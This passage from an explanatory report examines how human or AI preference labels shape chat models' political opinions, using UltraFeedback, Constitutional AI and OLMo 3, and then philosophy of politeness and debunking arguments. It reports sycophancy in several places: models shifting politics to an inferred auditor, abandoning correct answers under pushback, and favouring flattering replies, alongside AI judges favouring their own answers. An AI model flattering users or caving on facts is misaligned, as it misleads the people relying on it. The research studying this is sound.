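The opinion test must also account for chat models adapting their answers to the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models that all leaned left by default. When the person asking was described as a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved to the right, and those that had leaned furthest left moved the most. If training on progressive raters' labels made a model more agreeable, it might answer as if the questioner were progressive. Researchers should therefore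 ask each question with no stated identity, as a progressive, and as a conservative, and report the three results separately. They should also apply the earlier checks for answering habits, such as reversed wording.

Using one base model for all four conditions makes them easier to compare, but the result may not hold for other base models. Style would have a large effect in a model whose pretraining text strongly linked warmth to progressive politics, and might have almost none in another. Repeating the four conditions on a second base model, with the same replies and labels, would show how much the result depends on that link.

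## What happens when an AI does the rating?

Many chat models learn from preference data that no person labeled. If their opinions shift the same way as those of models trained on human labels, the shift doesn't require raters with particular demographics or convictions. But an AI judge may have picked up earlier raters' opinions during its own training, and human raters may still influence the models that learn from them directly.

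### How developers make labels without raters

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had each one answered by four models chosen at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. Ranking the answers by score yields about 340,000 comparison pairs.

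None of the four scales mentions politics, but two of them can reward surface features. Helpfulness includes being informative, which tends to favor longer answers. Honesty includes expressing uncertainty, which favors hedging when a model doesn't know. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent style from indicating quality. They included strong and weak models from the same families, so that answers in a similar style could be good or bad. They didn't balance political positions in this way.

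In *constitutional AI*, the judge follows written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method at Anthropic to make models less harmful. They showed a judge model two replies to a harmful prompt and one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and asked which reply fit the principle better. The label was a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}$$

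Here $p(A)$ and $p(B)$ are the probabilities the judge gave to the letters A and B. Under one principle, the judge chooses the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The principle covers both values and manner, so a single label can't show which decided the choice.

The judge was usually a base model, but people still supplied many of the labels. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. A model tuned on human helpfulness labels also wrote and revised the example answers for supervised fine-tuning.

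When trained for too long, the models began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. So a warm tone can become excessive even without human labels for harmlessness, though the human labels for helpfulness may have contributed here.

### OLMo 3's preference pairs

*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its own model, describes no human comparisons in the preference data. In one part of the data, nobody compares the answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B writes every preferred answer, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B writes every rejected one. This method, called *delta learning*, relies on the larger model usually giving the better answer.

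In another part, GPT-4.1 judges answers from a pool of models, and the answer it rates worst becomes the rejected one. The developers' first pool was mostly strong models, and training on its answers brought no improvement, probably because the answers were too similar in quality. They then included answers from weaker models in every set.

People influenced the result in other ways. Many prompts came from real users, and human taste in style affected the model through the developers' decisions instead of through labels. The developers chose between trained versions partly by trying them out, and they almost always preferred a version that gave shorter, more direct answers. Both kinds of data had favored long answers, so the developers limited the difference in length within the chat and multi-turn pairs to 100 tokens.

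AI judging continues after DPO. In the chat version, mathematics and code account for just under half of the 171,950 prompts in the last training stage, though Ceron and colleagues describe that stage as mostly mathematics and code. Another 29% are general chat, including prompts from a collection that contains political debates. Qwen3-32B scores the answers to the general chat prompts. The AI judge may therefore have caused part of the late rise in agreement with users' opinions that Yang and colleagues found.

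OLMo 3 shows that developers can build a capable chat model without new human comparisons, but it doesn't show how many developers have stopped using them. For example, the reward model used for Mistral's Ministral 3 may have been trained on human labels.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs that GPT-4 also judged. Ties were allowed, so random choices would agree about a third of the time.

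| Judges compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two students | 56.1% |
| GPT-4 and one student | 59.7% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of students | 68.6% |

GPT-4 agreed with the students slightly more often than they agreed with one another. But overall agreement is a poor measure of agreement on politics. In OLMo 3's DPO data, about 2% of documents lean left or right. If political pairs were equally rare, a judge could reverse every political label and lose at most about two percentage points of agreement.

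An AI judge can also favor the same answers as most human raters but produce a more one-sided reward than they would. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the implied score gap is 0.41, as in the earlier example. A judge that picks A 95% of the time implies a gap of 2.94.

Bai and colleagues had a similar problem when they let the judge reason before choosing. The judge's probabilities came close to 0 or 1, and the trained models gave more extreme responses. They got better results by limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%, which also limits the implied gap to 0.41.

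Human and AI ratings can be similar on average but differ widely on individual test sets. Cui and colleagues compared their tuned model with OpenAI models on 266 pairs for which the students had a majority verdict. Across three test sets, the tuned model's average win rate was 64.3% according to the students and 67.3% according to GPT-4. The table shows the tuned model's wins and losses on two of the sets, with ties omitted.

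| Judge | Evol-Instruct, wins / losses | UltraChat, wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.1% / 14.3% | 46.3% / 34.1% |
| GPT-4 | 57.1% / 34.1% | 61.0% / 21.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 59.6% / 39.0% | 73.5% / 19.7% |

The AI judges came from different companies, but all of them rated the tuned model lower than the students did on Evol-Instruct and higher on UltraChat. Using several AI judges may therefore fail to cancel out their biases.

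AI judges have some well-known biases. *Olmo 3* notes that they tend to prefer longer responses, and Cui and colleagues warn of biases toward certain styles and answer positions. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, commercial chat models also favored sycophantic replies far more than people did.

### Do AI judges favor their own answers?

*Self-preference* is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. It could change a chat model's opinions even if the judge had no political preference, because a judge that favors its own wording would also reward the positions it usually expresses in that wording.

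GPT-4 was one of the 17 models in UltraFeedback's pool. Four models were chosen at random for each prompt, so GPT-4 would have scored one of its own answers for about 24% of the prompts. Cui and colleagues didn't measure whether it favored its own answers.

Their comparison with the students is a weak test of whether GPT-4 generally favors its own family of models. In both test sets in the table, the opposing answers came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. If GPT-4 had this bias, it should have chosen those answers more often than the students did. It did so on Evol-Instruct but not on UltraChat.

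OLMo 3's training leaves more room for self-preference. Qwen3-32B wrote many of the preferred answers for DPO, which taught OLMo 3 to write more like it, and then scored OLMo 3's chat answers in the next stage. A simple measure of self-preference would be:

$$S = P(\text{judge picks its own answer}) - P(\text{people pick that answer})$$

A positive $S$ could also mean that the judge notices quality that people miss. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a third model rewrite both answers in its own words. If $S$ then fell toward zero, the judge was probably responding to wording.

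### Measuring a judge's politics

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4.1, on one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced response. On a scale where positive means left, the average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. The balanced response therefore scored about 22 points to the left of the midpoint between the other two. The judges agreed closely, although the researchers had chosen them for their different political leanings.

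The judges placed responses on a scale instead of choosing between them, so this isn't evidence that they would prefer left-leaning answers. A judge that treated its own progressive views as the center might place a balanced response to the right. There was only one balanced response, so its score may also reflect something specific to that text.

### Sycophancy without human labels

OLMo 3 became more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged after preference optimization without human labels. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions that it had answered correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 different ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rise was much smaller in Yang and colleagues' test of factual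 pushback, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

The labels didn't favor agreement with the user either. About 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a position in the user's prompt. When only one answer endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues traced the increase in sycophancy to the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on the 125,000 delta-learning pairs raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in to 35%, while reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half the full increase. In 15 further models, the rate tended to be higher when the model that wrote the preferred answers was more sycophantic relative to the one that wrote the rejected answers ($R^2 = 0.76$).

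The mathematics of preference optimization explains how this can happen. If model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is $\ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities the two models give to answer $y$. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the tuned model gives:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

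The trained model moves toward whatever $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not anyone intended it. The same could happen with opinions. The table uses $\beta = 0.5$ and a made-up model that supports immigration in half of its answers before training.

| Support in preferred answers | Support in rejected answers | Trained model's support |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
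| 70% | 80% | 25% |

In the last row, most of the preferred answers support immigration, but the trained model shifts against it because the rejected answers support it even more often. So counting the positions in preferred answers isn't enough to predict which way a model will shift. Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, so the changes would be smaller.

Deleting suspicious examples may not prevent such a shift. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most linked to sycophancy, but this had little effect because the signal was spread across the whole dataset.

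But AI judging doesn't always increase sycophancy. GPT judged all of Tülu 3's preference data, and Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that data with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. They tested only factual pushback, so we don't know whether political opinions spread the same way through delta learning. It is plausible, because Liu and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on its politics through answers to mathematics questions.

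### Models trained on each kind of label

Bhatia and colleagues provide the closest comparison of opinions. They trained the same SFT models on UltraFeedback's AI labels and on Anthropic's human labels, and report that stances stayed mostly stable with both, although some of the UltraFeedback shifts described earlier were substantial.

The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. In both datasets, the two answers in most pairs differ little in stance, so a progressive person and a conservative AI judge could produce very similar labels.

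Anthropic's earlier models, trained on human harmlessness labels, often refused to discuss controversial questions because raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. The Constitutional AI models, trained on AI harmlessness labels, were almost never evasive. They would probably have scored as less neutral than the earlier ones on an opinion survey that counts refusals as neutral.

But the difference may come from the instructions rather than from who did the labeling. Bai and colleagues wanted the new models to explain their objections, while the earlier raters weren't told to avoid evasive replies. The AI-labeled models also went through a different SFT stage.

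No published study appears to have trained one model on people's labels and another on an AI judge's labels for the same pairs of political responses, then compared the models' opinions. The two responses in each pair would need to match in style but take opposite positions, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

### Have AI judges inherited raters' opinions?

The main objection to using AI-judged data as evidence is that the judges learned from people. Human feedback helped train GPT-4, so UltraFeedback may pass on the values of GPT-4's raters. Models that write the candidate answers may have learned from human raters too. Qwen3-32B could have become sycophantic this way before anyone used its answers to train OLMo 3.

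Judges also learn from pretraining text, and most of the people who wrote it never rated a chatbot's answers. If a judge's politics come from that text, the demographics of hired raters don't explain those politics. Christian and colleagues traced the differences between Gemma and Llama to the base models, which shows that a judge can have values that no rater taught it.

#### Judges made from base models

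Bai and colleagues showed that a base model, which has had no preference training, can work as a judge. But a model tuned on human feedback had helped create the replies the judge compared. A cleaner test would use a base model to write the replies too.

Even a base model may have learned from text written by a chatbot. OLMo 3's developers used an earlier chat model, OLMo 2 Instruct, to write exercises for the last phase of pretraining. To avoid this, researchers would need a base model whose training text contains little or no chatbot output, such as one trained before chatbots became common.

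#### Judges with opposite principles

Researchers could also give the same judge opposite principles. One principle would tell it to prefer progressive answers, and the other would tell it to prefer conservative ones. The judge would label the same pairs under each principle, and each set of labels would train a copy of the same model. If $s_P$ and $s_C$ are the resulting changes in progressive answers, then:

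$$\text{shared part} = \frac{s_P + s_C}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of the principle} = \frac{s_P - s_C}{2}$$

Suppose the share of progressive answers rises by 20 points in a model trained with the progressive principle and falls by 10 in one trained with the conservative principle. The principle then moves answers 15 points in either direction, on top of a five-point progressive shift in both models. That shared shift could come from the judge's inherited political leanings, its style preferences, the candidate answers or the training itself. If the principle had a large effect, that would show that the developer's instructions can outweigh the judge's other preferences.

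#### Rewards without judgment

Automatically checked rewards avoid the problem of an inherited judge. In *Olmo 3*'s RL-Zero experiments, developers trained the base model with reinforcement learning, without SFT or preference optimization. In the mathematics version, a program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was not. Other versions ran tests on code or checked whether answers followed precise instructions.

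Asking the base model and the mathematics version the same political questions would show whether opinions can shift without any judgment of style or values. The chat and mixed versions would not suit this test because an AI judge scored their chat answers. The mathematics version may still respond poorly to survey questions, as base models do. The developers tested these models on reasoning tasks but reported no results for political opinions.

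### What AI-judged data can rule out

When an AI judges the training data, the personal reactions of new human raters can't directly cause a shift in the model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues found such a shift, an increase in support for climate action, in training on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. The people who rated GPT-4's own answers could still have influenced the shift indirectly, as could the people who wrote GPT-4's scoring instructions.

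AI-judged data also can't show that surface bias caused a shift, because an AI judge, like a person, can prefer a position, a style or both. In delta learning, a shift can even come from a difference that no judge considered between the two models that wrote the answers.

Raters can still affect a model's opinions, even though those opinions can also shift without raters. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* trained each pair of models on the same questions and candidate answers, varying only the political makeup of the synthetic feedback. The models diverged in a consistent political direction across runs, and stronger preference training widened the gap. The study didn't train two models separately on the same mix of feedback, so some of the divergence may have been random, but chance wouldn't explain the consistent direction. The politics of the people or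 models that label answers can therefore affect the result when those answers offer a real political choice.

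## Are agreeableness, hedging and politeness values themselves?

Suppose a rater compares two answers about euthanasia and picks the more polite one because they believe people who disagree about death owe each other respect. That is a moral belief, and the rater might defend it as firmly as any view on euthanasia. Under the definitions used so far, though, the preference counts as surface bias because the belief isn't about euthanasia. Whether such a preference is a value depends partly on whether manners belong to morality, which philosophers and psychologists dispute.

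### Manners as convention

Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), pointed out that rules of etiquette apply to people regardless of what they want. The rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person still applies to a guest who thinks it is nonsense, but most people would accept that this guest may have no reason to follow it. Likewise, a rater who marks down an impolite answer might be applying a rule correctly without having found a fault that matters.

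Foot's main target, however, was the special authority of morality. She argued that moral rules, like rules of etiquette, don't automatically give everyone a reason to act. Someone who ignores moral rules may be a villain but isn't necessarily irrational. People have reasons to act morally if they care about things like justice or the suffering of others. By the same reasoning, people who care about others' feelings have a reason to be polite, so her argument doesn't show that politeness is morally empty.

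Foot did see differences between etiquette and morality. Etiquette requires only the right act, while moral judgment also depends on the motive, as when someone gives to charity only to win praise. She also doubted that anyone could be devoted to correct behavior the way people are devoted to liberty.

In work that began in the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel studied how people distinguish moral rules from conventions. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how he and others asked children whether acts such as hitting a classmate or wearing pajamas to school would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them, or if they happened in another place. By the age of four, most children said that hitting would still be wrong but that the pajamas would be fine. Turiel classed a judgment as moral if it didn't depend on authority or place, and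 expected people to justify it by harm, injustice or rights. The standard examples of breaking a convention include calling a teacher by her first name, which is a matter of politeness.

Researchers could ask raters similar questions, such as whether it would be all right for a chat model to use bulleted lists if its developer wanted them, or to mock a grieving user if its developer allowed it. A rater who says yes to the first and no to the second treats formatting as a convention and mockery as a wrong.

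Some bad manners do produce the moral pattern. Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. Many condemned this even if the hosts had said it was allowed, which Nichols attributed to disgust. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought the act had negatively affected the other guests, and those who saw harm were more likely to condemn it even with the hosts' permission.

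Royzman and colleagues later distinguished harm that depends on a convention from harm that doesn't. Wearing pajamas to work upsets people only because they expect other clothes, whereas torturing a puppy hurts it whatever anyone expects. Rudeness can involve both. Calling a teacher by her first name causes her real humiliation, but only where people take it as an insult.

Turiel's questions may not identify moral judgments reliably, though. Philosophers have never agreed on what makes a judgment moral. Researchers including Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, have also challenged the idea that the features in Turiel's test always occur together. Even a reliable test would show only that a rater sees politeness as a moral matter, not that the rater is right.

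### Manners as respect

Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, argues that politeness is part of treating people with respect. In her account, people acknowledge each other's worth indirectly when they take others' goals into account, and directly when they treat them politely. Even in a community where everyone lets everyone else choose and act freely, she argues, a member who examined their fingernails whenever someone spoke to them would fail to treat the speaker with respect. Similarly, a researcher who reads an expert's papers but rolls their eyes whenever she speaks hasn't properly acknowledged her expertise.

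Buss responds to the objection that manners vary between societies while basic moral duties do not. She argues that the signs of politeness vary more than what they express. She cites David Hume's example of a Spanish host who leaves the house before his guest to show that the guest is now its master. In other countries the host leaves last, also as a mark of regard.

Buss adds that a code of behavior can fail as a code of manners. Until recently, strict Brahmins in India followed rules that required them to humiliate Untouchables. If politeness meant only following local rules, these humiliations would have counted as polite.

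Other cases are harder for Buss's view. A code that requires men to hold doors for women may imply that women are inferior, or it may express real respect while reflecting injustice elsewhere in society. Buss says reasonable people disagree about this, and she doubts anyone can prove that respect requires politeness.

Buss's argument is about people, whose courtesy can express regard for others. It isn't clear that a chat model has any regard to express, but a rater could still value its politeness because a rude answer can humiliate the reader. Buss also thinks everyday courtesies teach people to see one another as worthy of respect, so a rater might worry about what people would learn from millions of rude answers.

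Calhoun (2000), in *The Virtue of Civility*, places more weight on communication. She defines civility as the display of respect, tolerance or considerateness. Love (2017), in *Civility*, quotes her example of a man who carefully walks around his neighbor's lawn while sarcastically promising not to step on the "precious grass". He respects the neighbor's wishes but isn't civil. A display works only if the other person recognizes it, so Calhoun ties civility to a society's shared signs of respect. This could partly explain why groups rate the politeness of the same email differently. They may value respect equally but read the signs differently.

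Love objects that the shared signs of respect can be morally wrong. He imagines Mina, who lives under a dictator whose purge killed her family. Custom requires guests to bless the dictator when they enter a house. Mina bows and thanks her hosts instead, and on Calhoun's account she has failed to display respect. Love would call it civil to dispute someone's ideas in a way that respects the person's worth, whether or not it follows local custom.

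Calhoun can reply that unrecognized respect leaves the other person unsure where they stand. Love accepts that recognizable displays of respect support people's self-esteem and encourage them to take part in public life, but he doesn't think this justifies following a custom one believes to be wrong.

Some critics say that civility sacrifices justice for the sake of getting along. *Civility and disappointment*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, answers that civility also keeps conflicts over shared resources and decisions from becoming contests for dominance.

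Buss and Love agree that respecting someone doesn't require agreeing with them. Buss says that a person can acknowledge another's dignity while condemning their opinions, and Love holds that people owe civility to one another, not to one another's views. A rater can therefore value politeness without wanting the model to endorse whatever the user says.

### Different reasons for the same words

In conversation, politeness and agreement are often hard to separate. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) explains polite speech in several languages through the idea of *face*, or a person's standing in relation to others. Disagreement threatens *positive face*, the wish for approval, and an order threatens *negative face*, the wish to be free from imposition. Brown and Levinson's strategies for avoiding disagreement include token agreement, white lies and hedged opinions. This could be one reason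 agreement, hedging and politeness often appear together in answers.

Politeness theory covers how people protect face, not whether they should. Someone may soften a criticism out of concern for the listener or to get something from them. Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* discusses politeness both as a strategy and as a marker of social position. Researchers who study Chinese and Polish have disputed whether face works the same way in every culture. So a label that favors a soft answer doesn't show what the rater valued in it, and the possible reasons differ for agreeableness, hedging and politeness.

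#### Hedging

*On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse* (Wilamová, 2005) describes hedges as expressions that weaken a statement, for example to soften a refusal or criticism. But a hedge can also express real uncertainty. An answer about euthanasia might hedge on whether legalization puts pressure on disabled patients because the evidence is unclear. If the evidence became clear, a rater who valued honesty would want that hedge removed.

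Someone who is certain about euthanasia can still truthfully say that thoughtful people disagree about it, and saying so shows respect for people on the other side. But "This is a complex and personal matter" may be a way to avoid the question. One sign of evasion is that the same sentence would fit an answer about almost any other disputed subject.

#### Agreeableness

Unlike kindness, which is meant to do a person good, flattery is meant to please them or win their approval. The difference shows mainly when the user is wrong, so when Chatbot Arena users prefer replies that endorse even invalid moral claims, they seem to want flattery more than kindness.

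Buss shows how politeness can also conflict with kindness. In her example, a job candidate has sneezed something onto his collar without noticing, and a stranger in the waiting room hesitates to tell him because it seems rude, though the candidate would surely want to know. Buss quotes John Stuart Mill's wish that people would point out each other's faults more freely than "common notions of politeness" allowed. She leaves open whether the rule against interfering is morally defensible, but suggests that it can stop people from giving help they owe one another.

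#### Politeness

Polite words can express respect for a person or deference to their power. According to Duy Tan University's *Politeness theory and the concept of face*, Brown and Levinson's theory is that how politely people speak depends partly on social distance and relative power. Buss accepts that students may owe teachers some forms of deference that teachers don't owe them, as long as everyone receives basic respect.

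Researchers could separate respect from deference by changing the user's status while keeping the question the same. A rater who values respect should want a hospital cleaner and a surgeon to receive equally courteous answers about euthanasia. A rater who prefers deference would want more courtesy, or less open disagreement, when the surgeon asks. The link between politeness and conservatism in people may involve respect for social rules as well as for individuals.

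### Testing a preference for a hedged answer

Suppose a user asks whether voluntary euthanasia should be legal for terminally ill adults. The hedged answer is "Probably yes, for patients who ask repeatedly, although the risk of pressure on disabled people is a serious concern." The blunt answer is "Yes. Dying people have a right to decide, and the objections are weak." Both support legalization, so a rater who picks the hedged answer hasn't revealed which side they are on, though an opponent might prefer it because it is more moderate. Four tests could help show whether the preference is substantive, meaning that the rater has a reason for it beyond liking how the answer sounds.

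A preference for hedged or polite answers may count as a value if the rater would endorse it on reflection. To test this, researchers could show raters that they usually picked the softer answer, whatever the subject, and ask whether a model should learn from that pattern. Some may say they value honesty about risks, while others may decide they just liked how the softer answer sounded. People can invent good reasons afterward, so researchers should check whether the stated reason predicts their new choices.

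Researchers could test whether raters still prefer the hedged answer when it takes twice as long to read, or when they must give up a little of their pay to choose it. Foot's doubts about devotion to etiquette suggest that a preference for correct form alone would soon weaken. But she also notes that people work hard for many ends that have nothing to do with morality. If raters kept choosing the hedged answer, that would show their preference is strong, but not that it is moral.

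**Does the preference vary with what is at stake?** The question could come from a student preparing for a debate or from someone whose dying father has asked for help to end his life. Honesty about uncertainty matters more when someone may act on the answer, so a rater who prefers hedging because they value honesty should prefer it more strongly in the second case. A preference that stays the same could still be a value. Buss points out that good manners require something specific in almost every encounter, so a rater who valued basic courtesy would want it in both cases.

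**Does the preference give way to truth?** Suppose the user wrongly believes that euthanasia is already legal throughout the United States. The blunt answer corrects the mistake, while the hedged one says only that the law is complicated. A rater who likes hedging because it is honest should pick the blunt answer. A rater who values politeness may pick it too. Buss thinks politeness usually gives way when it conflicts with people's more basic interests.

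The table shows how often two made-up groups of raters might pick the hedged answer.

| Version of the comparison | Raters who value honesty about uncertainty | Raters who like a soft tone |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 70% | 70% |
| After seeing their own pattern of choices | 70% | 55% |
| Hedged answer takes twice as long to read | 66% | 52% |
| User is deciding about a dying parent | 82% | 70% |
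| Hedged answer leaves a factual mistake uncorrected | 15% | 60% |

The original comparison can't separate the groups, but the other versions can. A preference based on honesty should persist despite a small inconvenience but disappear when the hedged answer hides an important fact. A taste for hedging might persist in both cases if it is strong, or in neither if it is weak.

Even if the preference passed every test, it would be a value about how to answer people, not a view about euthanasia. The raters would have endorsed a change that made the model discuss euthanasia more carefully, but not one that made it support euthanasia more often because supportive answers in the training data usually had a softer tone.

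### When an opinion comes from a taste for tone

An opinion with this origin may seem discredited, but the conclusion has to be narrower. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of arguments that use a belief's causes against it. The *causal premise* says that some process explains why a person holds the belief. The *epistemic premise* says that the process doesn't track the truth, like deciding by the toss of a coin. If both are true, the belief is unjustified. For a chat model that supports euthanasia, the argument would run:

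1. The model supports euthanasia because raters liked a soft tone, which was more common in supportive answers.
2. Liking a soft tone doesn't track the truth about euthanasia.
3. So the raters' choices give no reason to think that the model's answer is right.

The last step differs slightly from Kahane's because a model's opinion isn't necessarily a belief. The argument applies instead to people who trust the model's answer because human raters seemed to approve of it.

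Kahane discusses a similar point by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The fact that everyone shares an attitude is not evidence that it is justified if evolution would have given everyone that attitude either way. Similarly, if raters would have picked the supportive answers for their tone whatever they thought about euthanasia, their choices are not evidence of their views on it.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $E$ mean that most raters endorse legal euthanasia, and let $S$ mean that the trained model supports it:

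$$\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(\text{not } E \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(S \mid \text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)}$$

If raters' convictions drive the result, the model might support euthanasia 90% of the time when most raters endorse it and 20% of the time when they don't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that most raters endorse euthanasia should become 82% confident after seeing the model support it. If tone alone drives the result, the model might support euthanasia 80% of the time in both cases, so the observer should stay at 50%.

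#### What the argument leaves open

Kahane stresses that an argument of this kind can't show that a belief is false. If raters' taste in tone explains why a model supports euthanasia, that isn't evidence against euthanasia. The argument can also apply to both sides, since a model trained on labels from people who like firm, confident prose might oppose euthanasia for an equally irrelevant reason.

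An opinion with a poor origin may still have good reasons behind it. Kahane mentions the suggestion that a painful skin disease gave Karl Marx his views on alienation. Even if it did, critics would have to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave. Likewise, a reader can assess a model's argument for euthanasia without knowing how the model came to make it. But a survey answer that is only an option letter contains no argument to assess.

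A developer might also discover where an opinion came from, examine the arguments and decide to keep it. The opinion would then have new support. Buss similarly argues that even if a code of manners began as a way for the powerful to control the weak, people can still ask what it means to those who follow it now.

Raters' convictions may explain part of a shift and their preferences about tone the rest, in which case their endorsement still provides some support. If people who know the evidence write more cautiously, raters who like caution may also slightly favor better-informed answers. That is more plausible for factual claims about how euthanasia laws work than for the moral question of whether people have a right to die.

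Kahane points out that debunking arguments assume *objectivism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes, because without such truths there is nothing for a process to track or miss. But whether raters endorsed the model's opinion is an ordinary fact about people, so evidence that they were responding only to tone counts against endorsement on any theory of morality.

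Raters' convictions are open to the same kind of doubt. Kahane quotes Peter Singer's suggestion that people may hold their views on voluntary euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Singer means to cast doubt on traditional views, but Kahane replies that Nietzsche would have traced Singer's own utilitarianism to the same religious tradition. So even if a model's opinion on euthanasia comes from its raters' beliefs, that alone doesn't make the opinion well founded.
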